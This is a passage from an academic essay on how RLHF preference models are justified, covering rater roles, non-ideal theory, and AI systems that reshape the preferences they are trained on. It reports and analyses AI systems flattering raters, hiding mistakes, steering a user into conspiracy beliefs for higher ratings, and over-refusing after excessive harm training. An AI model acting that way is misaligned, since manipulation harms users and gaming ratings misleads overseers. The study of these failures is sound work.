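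An engineer can't collect ratings under one role and defend them under another. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants agree with the designers 90% of the time and the other 60 agree 60% of the time, so overall agreement is 72%. A cut-off at 75% removes the 60 and raises agreement to 90%. This is sensible quality control if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it makes the ratings worthless as a poll or a vote because it excludes the dissenters. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits experts or the public with judgments that are largely its own. Vague instructions may also mix all the roles in one dataset, because raters told only that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless don't know whose idea of harm to apply.

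As a system's scope grows, it becomes harder to justify its preference model as an extension of the designers' judgment or by the authority of the raters' votes. Designers can extend their taste in tone to new prompts, but they may have no judgment to extend when the chatbot advises a farmer on a crop the designers have never heard of. A vote on a few thousand pairs of answers gives little authority for an answer unlike any of them, and hard optimisation tends to find such answers. Legislatures also keep meeting and can revise their decisions, but if a company consults its raters once and trains on the results for years, it is hard to see why their verdict should still bind anyone.

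Coyne recommends splitting annotation by quality, which keeps each role narrow. But the system still has to act when the qualities conflict, so somebody must decide how to weight them. Coyne accepts this, and replies that any single reward already contains such weights. This leaves a further question of the same kind, which is whether the weights should come from designers, evidence or representatives.

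### Improving without describing the ideal

A thin model might also be justified as provisional. Its defenders then need to believe only that each version of the system is better than the last, not that the reward function is right. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends RLHF this way, using a distinction that John Rawls made famous in political philosophy. Ideal theorists first work out what a perfectly just society would be like, then use that picture to guide reform. Non-ideal theorists such as Amartya Sen hold that people can compare two arrangements and remove obvious injustices without such a picture.

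On this account, RLHF is non-ideal theory in practice. Raters pick the better of two answers, engineers patch failures as they appear, and most of the rules forbid harms instead of describing perfect conduct. In the 2026 journal version, Pattison argues that the supposed defects of preference-based training, such as its lack of fixed principles and its constant updating, are strengths when the world is complex and people disagree.

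He argues that moving closer to an ideal can make things worse. In a perfectly just world, race would be irrelevant to a hiring decision, so some engineers removed it from their data. But postcodes and employment histories still carried much of the same information, and without the data on race, developers found it harder to detect and correct the discrimination. He also argues that an ideal may be redundant. If we pick the ideal society by asking which one best realises certain basic values, we could use those values to compare real societies directly.

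Critics compare making one improvement after another to always walking uphill, which will probably lead to a minor peak unless the walker knows where the highest one is. Two changes may each be good alone but bad together, or a change that helps now may block a better one later. Pattison replies that AI will alter society, and with it what the best arrangement would be, so a fixed target could mislead too. He prefers to compare the problem to escaping a pit with many ways out, and argues that engineers learn more from studying what a chatbot must never do than from imagining a perfect one.

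Justifying a thin model by its limited use requires much less of the model. The reward function can misstate how much people care about things, and be wrong about comparisons nobody will ever need, as long as training on it produces a better system. This justification also fits much of what has happened so far, since language models have become much better at refusing toxic requests.

The defence still assumes that the comparisons favour the better answer and that each step is small. Pattison mentions that a model trained against harm for too many rounds stops answering. He takes this as evidence that the model was learning to avoid harm and not to pursue an ideal of justice. It also shows how optimisation can go wrong, because a refusal looks less harmful than a risky answer in nearly every individual comparison, but a chatbot that refuses everything is useless. Engineers can stop in time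 only if they also monitor something other than harm, such as helpfulness.

He concedes that an ideal may be needed for long-range planning, for promoting people's well-being rather than preventing harm, and for deep moral conflicts. All of these widen the system's scope. Long-range planning also removes the chance to correct mistakes. If a chatbot gives a rude answer, engineers can fix it within days, but the effects of a pension policy may take forty years to appear, which is too late to correct the policy for people who have already retired.

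### When the system changes its judges

Repeated correction works only if people's later judgments show whether earlier steps were mistakes, and they may not if the system has changed what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a separate reward function for each state of mind and letting the system's actions change that state.

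In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this, and rates the first step at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further step at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, and his rating at each step reflects what he wants at the time, the totals are:

| Steps the system plans for | Show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
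| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will change her if her average reward per step after the change can exceed, by any fixed margin, the most she could average without it. If the change loses 100 units of reward and then gains only 1 per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 100 steps.

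Planning less far ahead only partly solves the problem. Clickbait pleases a user now but makes her distrust the site later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. The timing of ratings also matters. In ordinary RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it, so a system can gain by flattering them or hiding its mistakes. If Bob rates the conspiracy theories only after they have converted him, even a system that plans one step ahead has an incentive to convert him.

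Suppose the engineers instead fix the reward function at the start and refit it every few months. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they first ask him, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to recover. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking him again may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. This is a direct problem for the non-ideal defence, because every comparison Bob makes is honest and his ratings have risen from −100 to 100, so the system has improved by his own reports.

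We can't tell from the numbers that anything went wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. If the conspiracy theories were instead piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, most people would approve. A defender of non-ideal theory can answer that we don't need a picture of the perfect life to know that conspiracy theories are bad for Bob. That seems right, but the judgment then comes from a view about truth or harm that his ratings don't contain, so we are no longer using the thin model fitted to those ratings to identify the improvement.

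Bob is a toy example, and such models match real training only loosely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real use. It used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than the average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage such responses either.

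These ratings don't prove that users were worse off, because Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, users choose whether to leave a rating, and some people may sincerely want to defer to a chatbot. Harm does seem to have occurred in two groups of about 50 cases each. In the first, users sent personal messages that Claude had written or coached, and they often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In the second, users adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most went on believing them. Asking users for feedback later could reveal that the messages were a mistake, but users who still held the false beliefs would tend to approve of the responses that endorsed them.

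The risk was also concentrated in conversations about subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, and was lower in technical ones. This supports restricting thin models to narrow tasks. It also suggests that the non-ideal defence is stronger when it relies for correction on testers who try to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, rather than on its regular users. The testers know they are looking for faults, so they are less likely to have adopted the chatbot's point of view.

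Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is the normal case, because people form preferences partly through interaction, so a system helps to produce the signals that engineers train it on. They would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being only within limits on how it may change her. One limit compares her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, and caps both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose a woman would otherwise keep preferring ten-minute videos, but an app shortens her preferred length by a minute each month. If the gap at any moment is capped at three minutes, the app breaks the limit in the fourth month, even if she was happy with every monthly change. Comparing each month only with the previous one would miss the accumulated change.

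The limits themselves require value judgments. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor instead of no influence, and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, endorse what happened. Bob, as a contented conspiracy theorist, would pass that test. A further limit forbids a system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Bob would fail that one, but only if someone else decides what the errors are.

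They also accept that simpler representations may be adequate for systems whose influence is small and brief, and propose that the requirements increase with the influence. The ticket finder could qualify, because the man uses it only a few times a month and whether he reached his meeting on time doesn't depend on preferences the app has given him. A chatbot that he talks to every evening about his mother would need a much richer model of his preferences than a record of which answers he liked.
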